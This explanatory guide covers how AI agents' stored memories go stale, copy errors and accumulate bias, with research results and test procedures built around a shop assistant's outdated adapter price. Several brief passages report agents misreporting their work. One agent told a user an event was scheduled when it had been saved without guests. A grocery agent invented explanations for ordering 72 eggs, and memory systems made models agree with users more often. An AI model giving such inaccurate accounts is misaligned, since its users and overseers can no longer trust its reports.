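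Many stores fall between these two types because their software merges or deletes some records and keeps others. A builder needs to know what happens to the old record when the agent writes a new one. If "adapter €49" overwrites "adapter €39", one successful price check corrects the price for every assistant that reads the record. If both records remain, the copy function determines how much the check helps.

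### Measuring the copy function of an agent

A builder can measure the copy function in a test copy of the agent's memory, with the same instructions and tools that the agent uses in normal work:

1. Choose at least 30 facts of the kind the agent handles, such as product prices. For each one, write a true record and a plausible false one.
2. Place *k* records in the agent's context, with none of them false. Ask an ordinary customer's question and note the answer and what the agent writes to memory. Repeat with one false record, then two, and so on up to *k*, shuffling the order each time.
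3. For each number of false records, calculate how often the agent stores the false value. This is γ. Keep the results for each fact as well, since an average can hide a few facts on which the agent copies errors easily.
4. Compare γ(1) with 1/*k* and γ(*k* − 1) with 1 − 1/*k*. The first comparison suggests whether a new error will spread, and the second whether a lone correct record can recover.
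5. Run the whole loop with the real search software, several times per fact and from several starting shares. Report how many runs end mostly false, because the average may describe none of them.

Choosing the number of false records avoids the problem with Gemma's curve, where the facts behind each row depended on how the runs had gone. The first step needs at least 30 facts. If the agent copies none of 30 single errors, its true copy rate is probably below 10%, just under the 12.5% threshold for eight retrieved records. Asking about one fact 30 times would give much weaker evidence, because that fact may be easy for the agent.

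The most important case for the shop is when all *k* records say €39 and the price tool returns €49. If the assistant even sometimes calls the tool and stores €49, the right price can return to the records. If it never calls the tool, γ(*k*) is 1 and the assistants will keep adding records of €39.

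## Finding facts that have gone out of date

An auditor who traced the shop's record of a €39 adapter would find a genuine reply from the price tool. In March the record is out of date, but it still names the right product and answers the customer's question directly, so a search that ranks records by similarity will keep finding it. The old record may even rank above its replacement if the shop's only notice is "winter offers have ended, list prices apply", which shares almost no words with "what does the adapter cost?"

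The way to catch a stale record depends on what information about the change reaches the agent. A new record may state the change explicitly, such as "adapter €49". Other information may only imply it, as the notice about winter offers does. Or someone may edit the price list without the agent receiving any information about it.

### Announced changes

An old fact can cause errors even when the new one is right beside it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) used a set of numbered statements and told the models that later statements replace earlier ones. For example, one statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd.

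For each of 74 questions, the researchers gave each model the current fact and three unrelated statements. They then replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete fact. Correct answers fell from 74 to 33 for Qwen2.5 and from 74 to 65 for Qwen3. All 50 new errors repeated the obsolete fact. The number of statements stayed the same, so a longer context cannot explain the drop. Some of the drop may come from the models' familiarity with the obsolete facts, since Beaumarchais, for example, really did write the play. The drop might be smaller for unfamiliar facts, such as a shop's old prices.

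Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, compared ways of keeping old facts out of answers. The test uses real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. When the software kept every version, a similarity search ranked an outdated one first for 53% of the 468 test questions. Two models, Qwen2.5 and GLM-4.6, then answered from the top five records:

| Method | Current version ranked first | Correct without dates (Qwen / GLM) | Correct with dates shown (Qwen / GLM) |
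|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, search by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% / 61.1% | 95.9% / 95.7% |
| Same, with the newest of the top results first | 92.5% | 32.9% / 67.7% | 95.7% / 94.4% |
| Overwrite a record if the new one is similar enough | 85.9% | 87.4% / 87.2% | 92.9% / 91.5% |
| Overwrite a record if the names match | 97.2% | 97.9% / 97.4% | 97.9% / 97.0% |

Putting the newest record first left the old one in the context, and Qwen did 22.9 percentage points worse than before. When Murshed reversed the order of the records, Qwen gained 13.9 points instead. Showing the year beside each record was far more dependable and required no deletions. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents that retrieved an old and a new value without dates averaged them, asked the user or picked the old one.

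Overwriting works only if the software can match records about the same fact. When later records used a short form such as "Ebrard" instead of "Marcelo Ebrard", exact name matching put the current version first for only 16.9% of questions. A looser name matcher, applied to both the records and the question, raised this to 83.1%.

Murshed also tested three existing memory systems and a reconstruction of a fourth, ERASE, on 150 of the facts. Each had a different weakness:

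| System | What it does with old records | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERASE | A model edits or deletes the records closest to each new one | With Qwen, it also deleted unrelated facts, and searches found no version of 13.3% of the facts |
| Graphiti | Marks them as invalid | Its default search ignored the marks |
| LangMem | Updates them | With GLM, it merged old and new values into one record |
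| Mem0 | An older release compares new records with stored ones | With Qwen, it sometimes updated a record's label but not its text; a newer release skips the comparison |

The choice of model mattered a lot. With GLM making the edits, ERASE led to 98.0% correct answers, the best result of the four. Using Graphiti's own marks raised its share of correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3%.

Removing old values can also remove information that someone still needs. In *Recall or Recheck?* (2026), a test of agents on mobile devices, more recent memory improved answers about the present but worsened answers about the past, and overall success changed by less than three points. Similarly, if a customer who paid €39 in February asks for a refund in March, the shop needs the old price, marked as a past price.

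### Implied changes

Someone who cycles to work and then breaks a leg will probably not tell an assistant to delete the record about cycling. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind, each with two relevant conversations hidden among unrelated ones. In half of the scenarios, both conversations concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as a broken leg undermines the record that the user cycles to work.

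The researchers asked about each scenario in three ways. The table gives the success rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the nine models they tested, and of CUPMem, their own memory system, which runs on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini:

| Type of question | Gemini, same fact | Gemini, related fact | CUPMem, same fact | CUPMem, related fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
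| Assumes the old fact: the user cycles daily, so plan the bike's maintenance | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Ordinary request: suggest a commute for this week | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually recognise an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but it often accepted the same fact when it was assumed in a question. For example, a customer might write, "Since the adapter is €39, how much are three?" Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and may do better.

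The scores also depend on what counts as an implied change. In one of the paper's examples, a user who lived in Portland mentions a bark scorpion driven indoors by dry heat, and the model is expected to conclude that the user has moved, although a cautious assistant might reasonably ask first.

Finding the new evidence was often not enough to produce a correct answer. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. For direct questions, its search found the new evidence in 77.5% of cases but ranked it first in only 5.2%, while it ranked the old evidence first in 88.2%. Ranking was only part of the problem. For ordinary requests, the search ranked the old evidence first in only 25.5% of cases, yet 78.6% of answers were wrong when it had found the new evidence.

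CUPMem handles the conflict when the new information arrives. A model searches for older records that the information might affect, including ones on related subjects, and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain. Chao and colleagues report that this raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from the first two types of question, and CUPMem still scored well below Gemini on ordinary requests.

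### When stale memory is worse than none

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, had four models cross a grid of 64 squares, some of them deadly holes. Each model had a stored note on whether every square was safe. The researchers then changed about 14% of the squares and showed the model the current grid as text. These are the shares of runs that ended in a hole:

| Model | With the old notes | With no notes |
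|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 8.0% |

GPT-4o's fatal runs with the old notes lasted 8.5 steps on average, against 14.5 for its successful ones, which suggests that it followed the notes straight into holes. When a model first removed notes that contradicted the grid, GPT-4o's death rate fell to 31.6%.

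The notes did not always make results worse. Qwen's results were nearly the same with and without them, and when squares changed during the run, GLM died slightly less often with the notes (3.2%) than without them (4.8%). Memory also had little chance to help in this test, because the current grid already contained everything the model needed.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested a sudden reversal, in which a tool that had worked for a task stopped working and another took its place. An append-only memory performed well while the tools stayed the same, but after the reversal it led to success on 21% of tasks, compared with 31% for no memory. Fixed programs made the choices in this test, so it shows how stale records can do harm but not how often they would mislead a language model.

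The paper also gives a condition for when this happens. Let ξ be the probability that a search returns a stale record, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and *b* the accuracy gained from records that are still true. Memory is worse than none if

ξη > *b*

Suppose 10% of price questions bring up a stale record and the shop's assistant always follows it. Correct records would then have to add at least 10 percentage points of accuracy to make up for the loss. They can hardly do that, because the price tool already gives the right answer.

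Zhou and colleagues' own system withdraws a record that has repeatedly led to failures, and the system succeeded on 95% of tasks after the reversal. However, it needs feedback on whether each action worked, which the shop's assistants don't get.

### When nothing announces the change

Earlier success can make an agent less likely to notice a silent change. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task, then changed one detail of the tool and gave them a similar task. In one case, they renamed a calendar tool's "attendees" field to "guests". The new name was in the tool's description, but an experienced agent used the old one. The calendar accepted the request and saved the event without any participants, and the agent told the user that the event was scheduled.

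When the documentation left out what a value meant, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 23% of tasks, compared with 63% for agents with no experience and 100% for agents with valid experience. When the documentation was complete, telling agents with outdated experience about the update raised their success only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read back the saved result and correct any mistake raised it to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but took two to three times as many model calls as agents with valid experience needed.

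Reading back the result comes too late if the action is a payment to the wrong person. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, propose checking the stored result before the agent uses it. Suppose an agent pays back a friend by looking up a phone number, finding the contact and then finding that person's payment address. With the address, the agent's memory stores each of these lookups and what it returned. The paper calls this a derivation certificate. Before the next payment, ordinary software repeats the lookups, and the agent may reuse the address only if

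*f*ⱼ(*W*ₜ) = *v*ⱼ for every *j*

Here *f*ⱼ is a lookup, *v*ⱼ is the value it originally returned, and *W*ₜ is the current state of the apps. If the phone number now belongs to someone else, the values no longer match and the agent works out the address again. The check itself needs no model calls.

Ren and Zhang tested this in simulated apps for payments, music, messages and notes. Each agent attempted the same task six times. After the third attempt, the researchers silently edited the data so that the correct answer or action changed. In a control version, the data stayed the same. These are the results for the last three attempts on 700 tasks, with costs that cover only use of the model:

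| Agent | Success, data unchanged | Success, data changed | Cost per success, unchanged | Cost per success, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory | 83.4% | 18.4% | $0.0138 | $0.0634 |
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | $0.0328 | $0.0349 |
| Memory with certificates | 80.7% | 70.6% | $0.0122 | $0.0233 |

After the change, the agent with certificates was barely more accurate than the agent with no memory, but it cost a third less per success. The agent with ordinary memory made the dangerous error of acting on the wrong target, such as an old payment address, in 143 of 849 attempts. The other two agents each did so once.

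The researchers changed the answer to every task, which would be unusual in practice. Based on the table, ordinary memory would succeed more often than no memory if fewer than about 18% of the answers changed. But that calculation treats all failures as equally bad, and a payment to a stranger is worse than an unfinished task.

Certificates caught all 537 outdated results they checked immediately after the change. But the researchers had already confirmed that their hand-written checks would catch the planted changes, so this is little evidence of how well certificates catch changes the researchers did not foresee. For questions such as which song has the most plays, the check looked only at the previous top few songs and whether any songs had joined or left the collection. In a separate test, this short check missed all 18 cases in which songs from further down rose to the top. A full check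 caught all 18 but needed about three times as many lookups. Unrelated changes caused no false alarms in 3,271 checks.

A language model can write the checks instead. On 87 unfamiliar tasks, the agent's success rate after the change was 55.9% with these checks, about the same as with no memory (55.2%). The cost was 23% lower than with no memory by the researchers' broader measure, which also counts lookups.

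Checking is worthwhile if it costs less than the work it is likely to save:

*C*_check < *p*(*C*_redo − *C*_reuse)

Here *p* is the probability that the stored result is still valid. A certificate saves nothing for the adapter's price, because checking the price means calling the price tool, which also returns a fresh price. It could help with a result that took more work, such as which adapter fits a particular laptop. If working that out again takes 10 units of work, reusing it takes 1, and it is still valid 80% of the time, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than 7.2 units.

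### Expiry dates

An expiry date is simpler than a certificate, but a date based only on a record's age is a guess. Ren and Zhang compared several time limits with an extended version of their system, which also tells the agent what has changed and can replay stored actions. Each of 49 tasks ran ten times, with changes at irregular intervals:

| Method | Success after changes | Relative cost per success, all attempts |
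|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 12.0% | 88.2 |
| Expire after 2 attempts | 69.6% | 112.9 |
| Expire after 3 attempts | 70.1% | 99.1 |
| Expire after 4 attempts | 65.8% | 91.3 |
| Extended certificates | 89.1% | 58.9 |

Short limits wasted work while nothing was changing and still let some old answers through. If a fact changes at random, on average once every *m* days, the chance that a record is out of date after *t* days is

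1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

If a price changes every 90 days on average, the chance that a stored copy is out of date reaches 5% after 4.6 days. To keep the chance below that, a shop would have to refresh the price about every four days, although most checks would find no change.

A stated end date is much more useful, and the price tool supplied one for the adapter. The shop can sort the facts its assistants store by how they change:

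| Kind of fact | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ends on a known date | Special offer | Expire the record on that date |
| Can change at any time and is easy to look up | Current price, stock level | Call the tool before every answer |
| Changes slowly and takes work to establish | Which adapter fits which laptop | Store the lookups and check them before use |
| Depends on the customer | Delivery address | Confirm before sending anything |
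| Describes the past | Price paid on 27 February | Keep, with its date |

The retrieval software should enforce expiry dates by leaving expired records out of the context, because a label alone may not be enough. When Xu and colleagues recorded the tool's version in the agent's notes, the loss from outdated experience fell only from 27 to 20 percentage points. The years in StaleBench helped because the models could choose between an old and a new value, but an assistant with only one stored price has no other value to choose.

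### Counting old answers

The shop can test these rules by planting changes in a test copy of its price list and memory store:

1. Ask the assistant for the prices of 120 products and let it save its own records. Hand-written records can hide the problem. Xu and colleagues found that agents succeeded in 88% of tasks when the researchers wrote a history that included a check of the result, but in 46% with their own history, because they copied the check.
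2. Change 60 of the prices without telling the assistant, and leave the other 60 alone. Choose products from each class in the table, and make every new price clearly different from the old one.
3. Ask for all 120 prices again in new sessions and in different words. Include questions that assume the old price.
4. For the changed products, count new prices, old prices and other answers separately. The share of old prices is the stale-answer rate. Errors on the unchanged products show how often the assistant goes wrong for other reasons.
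5. Repeat the test with an explicit announcement, and then with a notice that only implies the change.

If the assistant gives the old price for none of the 60 changed products, the true rate at which it gives old prices for similar products is probably below 5%. The shop should also count tool calls, since an assistant that looks up every price will pass the test but gain nothing from its stored prices.

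The tester sets the clock to 27 February and asks for the adapter's price, then moves the clock to 2 March, changes the price to €49 and asks again. The original assistants would answer €39 every time. If the old record had an expiry date of 28 February, the software would leave it out, and an assistant that then called the price tool would answer €49. The tester should also end the offer a day early, on 27 February. The record would not yet have expired, so only an assistant that checks the price before quoting it would answer correctly.

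## Measuring bias that builds up in memory

The shop can catch an outdated price by checking it against the price list, but it can detect a bias towards the more expensive of two adapters only by looking at recommendations to many customers. If the assistant saves its recommendations and reads them later, the bias may also grow, much as a pricing error can when an agent copies its own records.

Bias can enter the memory store in three ways:

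| Source of the bias | How the agent stores it | An invented case in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Users' remarks and choices | As background | A buyer complains that older customers never understand adapters, and the assistant saves the remark with the order |
| The agent's own decisions | As experience | The assistant recommends the dearer adapter, the customer buys it, and the assistant records a success |
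| A biased evaluator (a person or program that scores the agent's work) | As examples of good work | Software that rates conversations by sales value keeps only those that ended in a large order |

### Why single records can look harmless

Suppose 36 of the assistant's last 40 stored recommendations are for the more expensive adapter. Each record has a source, a date and a true statement, so each would pass the audit that exposed the €39 record. The skew is visible only when the recommendations are counted, and the count means little until someone checks what those 40 customers needed.

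In *From Personalization to Prejudice*, Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025) show how such a pattern can affect later decisions. They gave 1,000 simulated recruiters a history of ordinary shortlists, in which the chance of choosing a man or a woman followed the gender balance in each profession. In one test, a search returned ten men and ten women for each job, and GPT-4.1 ranked them after reading a summary of the recruiter's history. The researchers then calculated how much attention each gender would receive, weighting a candidate at rank *r* by 1/log₂(*r* + 1), so that first place counts twice as much as third.

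For recruiters who had shortlisted men, the ranking raised men's share of attention from 53% to 58%. For those who had shortlisted women, it cut men's share from 52% to 40%. No single shortlist would have revealed a problem, but GPT-4.1 classified 73% of the summaries as favouring or disfavouring one gender. An auditor should therefore read the conclusions an agent draws from its records as well as the records themselves. *Memories That Discriminate*, another study of hiring agents, also found that bias entered and spread through several steps of an agent's work, even with a safety-trained model. It raises the concern that a model's safeguards may miss such bias when the memories contain no openly stereotyped phrases.

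Removing explicit signs of gender from the histories and candidates' biographies reduced the change in men's share due to ranking to one percentage point for either kind of recruiter. But the search that chose the candidates still gave men 55% of the attention for one kind and 39% for the other. Some of that gap arises because recruiters who had shortlisted women were more likely to be hiring in professions with many women. Some may come from words such as "actress" and "waitress", which remained in the text.

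### Prejudiced remarks over 100 turns

The most detailed study of users' remarks is *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026). They wrote 3,776 scenarios covering race, gender, income, age, nationality, religion, sexual orientation, disability and appearance. Each requires a score from 0 to 100, such as a salary percentile or a rating of trust. The scenarios in each matched set differ in only one attribute, so a person's gender might change while the job and qualifications stay the same.

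Between tests, each agent answered exam questions for 100 turns and stored every exchange. A separate model, GPT-5-nano, rewrote 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the user's messages to reveal a prejudice in passing, but kept the exam question itself the same. The user might blame a failed project on an older colleague, express patronising concern about a group, or treat a stereotype as a known fact.

Every 20 turns, the researchers paused the agent and ran the scenarios. The agent could retrieve its memories during the test but stored nothing from it, so the test could not alter what it was measuring. They tested six models with each of three memory systems: Mem0, LangMem and Letta.

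To measure bias, they calculated how far the average scores of the groups spread around their common mean:

GBV = √[ (1/*K*) · Σ(*s*ₖ − *s̄*)² ]

Here *K* is the number of groups, *s*ₖ is the average score of group *k*, and *s̄* is the mean of those averages. GBV stands for generalised bias variance, although the formula gives a standard deviation. If three groups average 70, 66 and 62, the mean is 66 and the differences from it are 4, 0 and −4, so GBV is √(32/3), or about 3.27. If all groups have the same average, GBV is 0.

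The measure doesn't show which groups are favoured. If the group averages changed from 70, 66 and 62 to 62, 66 and 70, the spread would still be 3.27, even though the most favoured group had become the least favoured. An auditor should report the group averages alongside the spread.

How much bias accumulated depended on the model. Bias barely rose in GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, even when 30% of the questions contained a prejudice. It rose more in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next. The small model Llama-3.2-3B also accumulated little bias, which Ma and colleagues attribute to its weaker response to anything in its context.

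The increase in spread also depended on the memory system. By turn 80, DeepSeek's average spread had risen by 5.65 with Mem0, 2.31 with LangMem and 1.72 with Letta. Claude Haiku 3's had risen by 0.72 with Mem0, 2.43 with LangMem and 0.23 with Letta, so whether Mem0 or LangMem did worse depended on the model.

The models were already biased before these rises. Going by the published group scores, DeepSeek's average spread was about 7.2 before any conversation, so Mem0 raised it by nearly 80%. Gemini's starting spread was higher, about 8.5. Gemini gave people with high incomes an average score of 92.7 and people with low incomes 32.6. Some of that gap could be justified, because income may be relevant to a credit decision, but a flat curve does not show that a model is fair.

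In a further experiment, the researchers injected only one type of prejudice and measured the other eight. In 70% of these cross-domain comparisons, the spread was larger at turn 80 than at the start. Random variation alone would produce an increase in about 50% of them. For example, remarks about poor people being unreliable often coincided with lower scores for racial minorities. Prejudice about age, however, often reduced the other biases, possibly because those remarks directed the model's attention to efficiency.

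All these figures come from agents that the researchers deliberately exposed to prejudice. The figures indicate how much bias an agent may absorb from a given amount of prejudiced input, but not how often real users supply such input.

The runs with no injected prejudice would show whether bias grows by itself. Ma and colleagues plot these runs but report no numbers for them and draw no separate conclusion from them. Their paper therefore doesn't establish that memory increases bias when users' remarks are neutral.

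### Bias from an agent's own decisions

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that bias can arise from neutral material. The researchers asked models to fill 40 jobs in an imaginary city. In each round, one person from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, applied for a job such as doctor or cashier. The model chose one applicant and was told whether that person was a good fit. All four groups were equally likely to succeed, and their names carried no existing stereotypes.

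The models nevertheless began to sort the groups into different kinds of work. If each hire has a 90% chance of success, the first Tufa doctor will probably do well. A model may then keep hiring Tufa doctors to repeat that success and never try Aima doctors, who would do equally well. Its history is accurate but contains no evidence about the people it didn't hire.

The models divided jobs more sharply than human participants did, and newer and larger models did so more than older ones. This reverses the usual trend on single-question bias tests, where more advanced models tend to do better. When only 10% of hires succeeded, the models had more reason to try other groups, and some chose more evenly. In a related task on placing refugees, information about age and education also reduced the division, more than information about hair colour and tattoo shape did.

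In these experiments, Wu and colleagues kept the history in the conversation rather than in a separate memory store. An agent that saved the same history could carry the pattern into new sessions, but they did not test that.

### Bias from an evaluator

In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested whether an evaluator's preference can reach a later agent through memory. One agent wrote four answers to each question, and an evaluator that favoured long answers chose which to store. A second agent then answered questions using these memories. Liu compared the second agent's scores with its scores when an unbiased evaluator chose the memories, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one set of scores would have to move to match the other.

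| Bias and model | Distance between biased and clean memory |
|---|---|
| Length, DeepSeek V4-Chat | 13.18 |
| Length, DeepSeek V4-Chat, memories summarised | 2.03 |
| Length, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0 |
| Length, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 |
| Authority, 15 controlled runs | 0 |

Authority bias, here a preference for phrases such as "studies show", also appeared to spread in an early exploratory run, but none of the controlled runs repeated the result. Length bias spread only in the oldest of the three models, and summarising the memories removed most of the effect, presumably because summaries shorten long answers. Some spread appeared even when only a fifth of the memories came from the biased evaluator.

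Liu concludes from the zeros that newer models are immune, but the answers may have been too similar for the evaluator's choices to bring much bias into the memory. Liu reports generating all answers at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so the evaluator may have had four almost identical answers to choose from. Even in the successful test of length bias, the chosen answers averaged 298 words against 290. Liu also ran the Claude test only once. The size of the effect on V4-Chat is hard to judge too, because the paper describes evaluator scores as lying between 0 and 1, a range on which the distance could not exceed 1.

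### Stored profiles of users

A fixed user profile can distort an agent's answers even when nothing accumulates. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin gets an unexpected promotion, and the correct answer is that he most likely feels joy. The user's circumstances should not change that answer. The researchers removed nine questions whose answers human reviewers thought might reasonably vary with a person's background.

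They then placed a profile of the user in the model's memory. Each profile came in an advantaged version, with money and useful connections, and a disadvantaged one. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
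| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

Six of the 15 models did significantly better for advantaged users, by 1.3 to 5.2 percentage points. One, Qwen2.5 7B, did better for disadvantaged users. For Claude and Llama, though, adding any profile lowered performance by much more than the gap between profiles, so a test that compared only the two kinds of user would have missed most of the harm.

Newer models have replaced those in the table, and their results may differ. Fang and colleagues also found that training two small models on 500 examples of ignoring irrelevant profiles reduced the gap between users, but the models then followed other instructions less well.

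Memory can also strengthen a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Recalling Too Well* compares the memory systems Mem0, MemOS and Zep with agents that read the chat history. On science questions, the agents with memory systems gave in to the user's beliefs two to four times as often. In 87–91% of cases, their creative writing matched irrelevant preferences that the user had expressed earlier, compared with 47–55% for agents with the chat history. This comparison separates the effect of a memory system from the effect of knowing what the user said.

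### Choosing tools, sellers and products

Agents already prefer some tools and products to others before they store anything. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models groups of five tools that could all do the same job, such as reporting the weather. It measured bias as the share of choices that would have to switch to another tool for all five to be chosen equally often. If a model chose one tool 60% of the time and the other four 10% each, the bias would be 40%.

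Averaged across tasks, between 25% and 37% of choices would have had to change for the tools to be chosen equally often, and between 17% and 50% for the positions in the list to be chosen equally often. The models tended to choose a tool more often the closer its description was to the user's request. To reduce the bias, Blankenstein and colleagues first select the tools that can do the task, then pick one at random.

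*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found a similar effect in shopping. A product's position strongly affected whether an agent chose it, in ways that differed between models. The effect remained when agents received a plain list of data instead of a web page with pictures.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more expensive a product could be before sellers' wording stopped giving it an advantage. They showed a model two matched products, added a claim such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials, six kinds of wording each led the model to choose the product with the claim at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At 21.4%, one added sentence could make a customer's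 agent as likely to buy an adapter at about €59.50 as a matching one at €49.

None of these three studies tested whether memory strengthens the preference. The closest evidence concerns the settings an agent chooses after selecting a tool. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored personal preferences unrelated to the task. In one case, a user who liked to skim novels asked the agent to merge a large product catalogue, and the risk was that the agent would choose a quick data check over a thorough one.

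Across eight models, irrelevant preferences pushed 38–83% of the important settings towards a worse value, compared with 5–12% for neutral memories of similar length. The researchers had refined the cases to produce the strongest effect, so these rates are not estimates of how often this shift happens in normal use. They did not test which tool an agent selects.

A false memory can influence a purchase, as when agents bought an audiobook because of a false preference LangMem had generated. That experiment tested only how one stored preference affected one choice. No study here shows that an agent's preference for a seller or product grows as the agent stores more records of its own purchases.

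### A test for the shop

The methods above can be combined into a test of whether the shop's assistant is becoming more biased:

1. Write at least 100 requests that the cheaper adapter would satisfy. Make two versions of each that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as the customer's age. List the cheaper adapter first in half the requests and the dearer one first in the other half.
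2. Save a copy of the memory store at regular intervals, for example at the start and after every 20 conversations. Also prepare a store of neutral records of about the same length, to separate the effect of biased content from the effect of having any memories at all.
3. Run every request with an empty store, with the neutral store and with each saved copy. Start a new session each time, and let the assistant retrieve records but not write any.
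4. Record how often it recommends the dearer adapter, both overall and for each version of the request. Subtract the results for the empty store.
5. Build up the memory again from the start several times, because identical agents can develop different habits.

Suppose that, with an empty memory, the assistant recommends the more expensive adapter to 20% of both younger and older customers. After 100 conversations, the rates are 50% for younger customers and 70% for older ones. A gap of 20 percentage points has opened, but younger customers are also worse off, because their rate has risen by 30 points. If both rates had risen to 70%, measuring only the gap would have shown no bias.

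Small tests can also suggest bias where none exists. The spread can't fall below zero, so random variation pushes it above zero even when the agent is fair. If a fair agent's scores have a standard deviation of 10 and each of three groups has 25 independent cases, each group average has a standard error of 2. The spread will then typically be about √(2/3) · 2, or 1.6. To estimate how much spread chance can produce, the tester can shuffle the group labels within each matched set, recalculate the spread, and repeat 1,000 times. If few of the shuffled results are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

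### Fairness instructions and memory tags

The simplest remedy is a permanent instruction to ignore stereotypes and judge people on their qualifications. Ma and colleagues tested one when 30% of questions contained a prejudice. With LangMem, the instruction reduced the rise in bias by only 4% for DeepSeek and 15% for Claude. They found that it often made the model overcompensate in favour of marginalised groups, which also increases the spread.

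As an alternative, they had a second model, the auditor, check the memories for bias. The auditor could see only the passage it was checking, not the rest of the agent's long-term memory. If it found signs of bias, it attached a tag that named the type and direction of the bias and advised the agent how to treat the passage. The memory itself stayed in place. They describe tagging before storage in their summary, but checking after retrieval in their detailed account. A builder would have to choose between checking each record once before storage and checking after retrieval, which repeats the work but can use a better auditor later.

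The table shows how much the average spread rose by turn 80:

| Agent and memory system | No remedy | Tags from Llama-3.2-3B | Tags from DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Mem0 | 5.65 | 6.25 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek, LangMem | 2.31 | 1.85 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek, Letta | 1.72 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| Claude, Mem0 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Claude, LangMem | 2.43 | 2.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude, Letta | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

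With DeepSeek as the auditor, tags cut the rise in bias by 43–55%. With the small Llama model as the auditor, bias rose more in three of the six cases than it did with no remedy. Llama had been resistant to bias as an agent, and Ma and colleagues suggest that the same insensitivity kept it from detecting prejudice as an auditor. A shop considering a cheap auditor should first test it on remarks whose bias is known.

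Filtering out irrelevant memories has a similar weakness. Dabas and colleagues found that a filter removed every biased memory in their own cases, where personal and professional matters were completely separate. In harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories cut its rate of worse settings from 50% to 33%, but the rate with neutral memories was 7%.

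Tags and filters examine memories a passage at a time, so they are unlikely to help when each record is harmless. An auditor would find nothing to tag in "Tufa doctor, good fit". In the hiring experiment, Wu and colleagues got much better results by changing what the model was trying to achieve. They added a bonus of

1 / (1 + *n*)

where *n* is the number of people from the same group whom the model had already hired for that type of job. The first such hire earned a bonus of 1, the second ½ and the third ⅓. With this bonus, almost all the models spread jobs more evenly than random choice would have done, although Gemini remained biased. Telling the models to be fair helped much less.

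A bonus for variety can reduce the number of good hires if groups really differ in, for example, training. It would also be a poor fit for the shop, which has no reason to sell equal numbers of both adapters. The shop could instead count a sale as a success only when the assistant recommended the cheapest adapter that met the customer's needs.

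## Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith asked an AI agent to do his grocery shopping and received 72 eggs. The agent had put four cartons of 18 in an online cart, and Smith checked out, according to *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026). When Smith asked why there were so many eggs, the agent replied that it could find no note explaining the number, then suggested it had misread the line for eggs in his photo of the shopping list. Smith pointed out that the list had no such line, and the agent said it must have added the eggs for no reason.

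When Smith asked his question, the model produced a plausible answer from the conversation and any notes it could find, so neither explanation is a record of what happened. Claudius did much the same when it attributed its claim to be a person to an April Fool's joke. The real cause could have been an old order in the agent's memory, a misread item, or a faulty request to the grocery site. Even "without any reason" is a guess, since a missing note doesn't show that there was no cause. To tell these possibilities apart, Smith would have needed a log that the software made while the agent was shopping.

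### What to log

A useful log lets an auditor reconstruct what the model read, what it did and where the information came from. For the adapter that the shop's assistants quoted at €39 in March, each part of the log answers a different question:

| Log entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The full text the model read, including its instructions | Did the assistant have an instruction to check prices? |
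| The model's version and settings | Did its behaviour change after an update? |
| Each retrieved record, with its version and rank | Was "€39" in the context, and was a newer price there too? |
| Each tool request and the complete reply | Did the assistant call the price tool in March, and what had the tool returned in February? |
| Each write, with the old text, the new text and the source | When did the end date disappear? |

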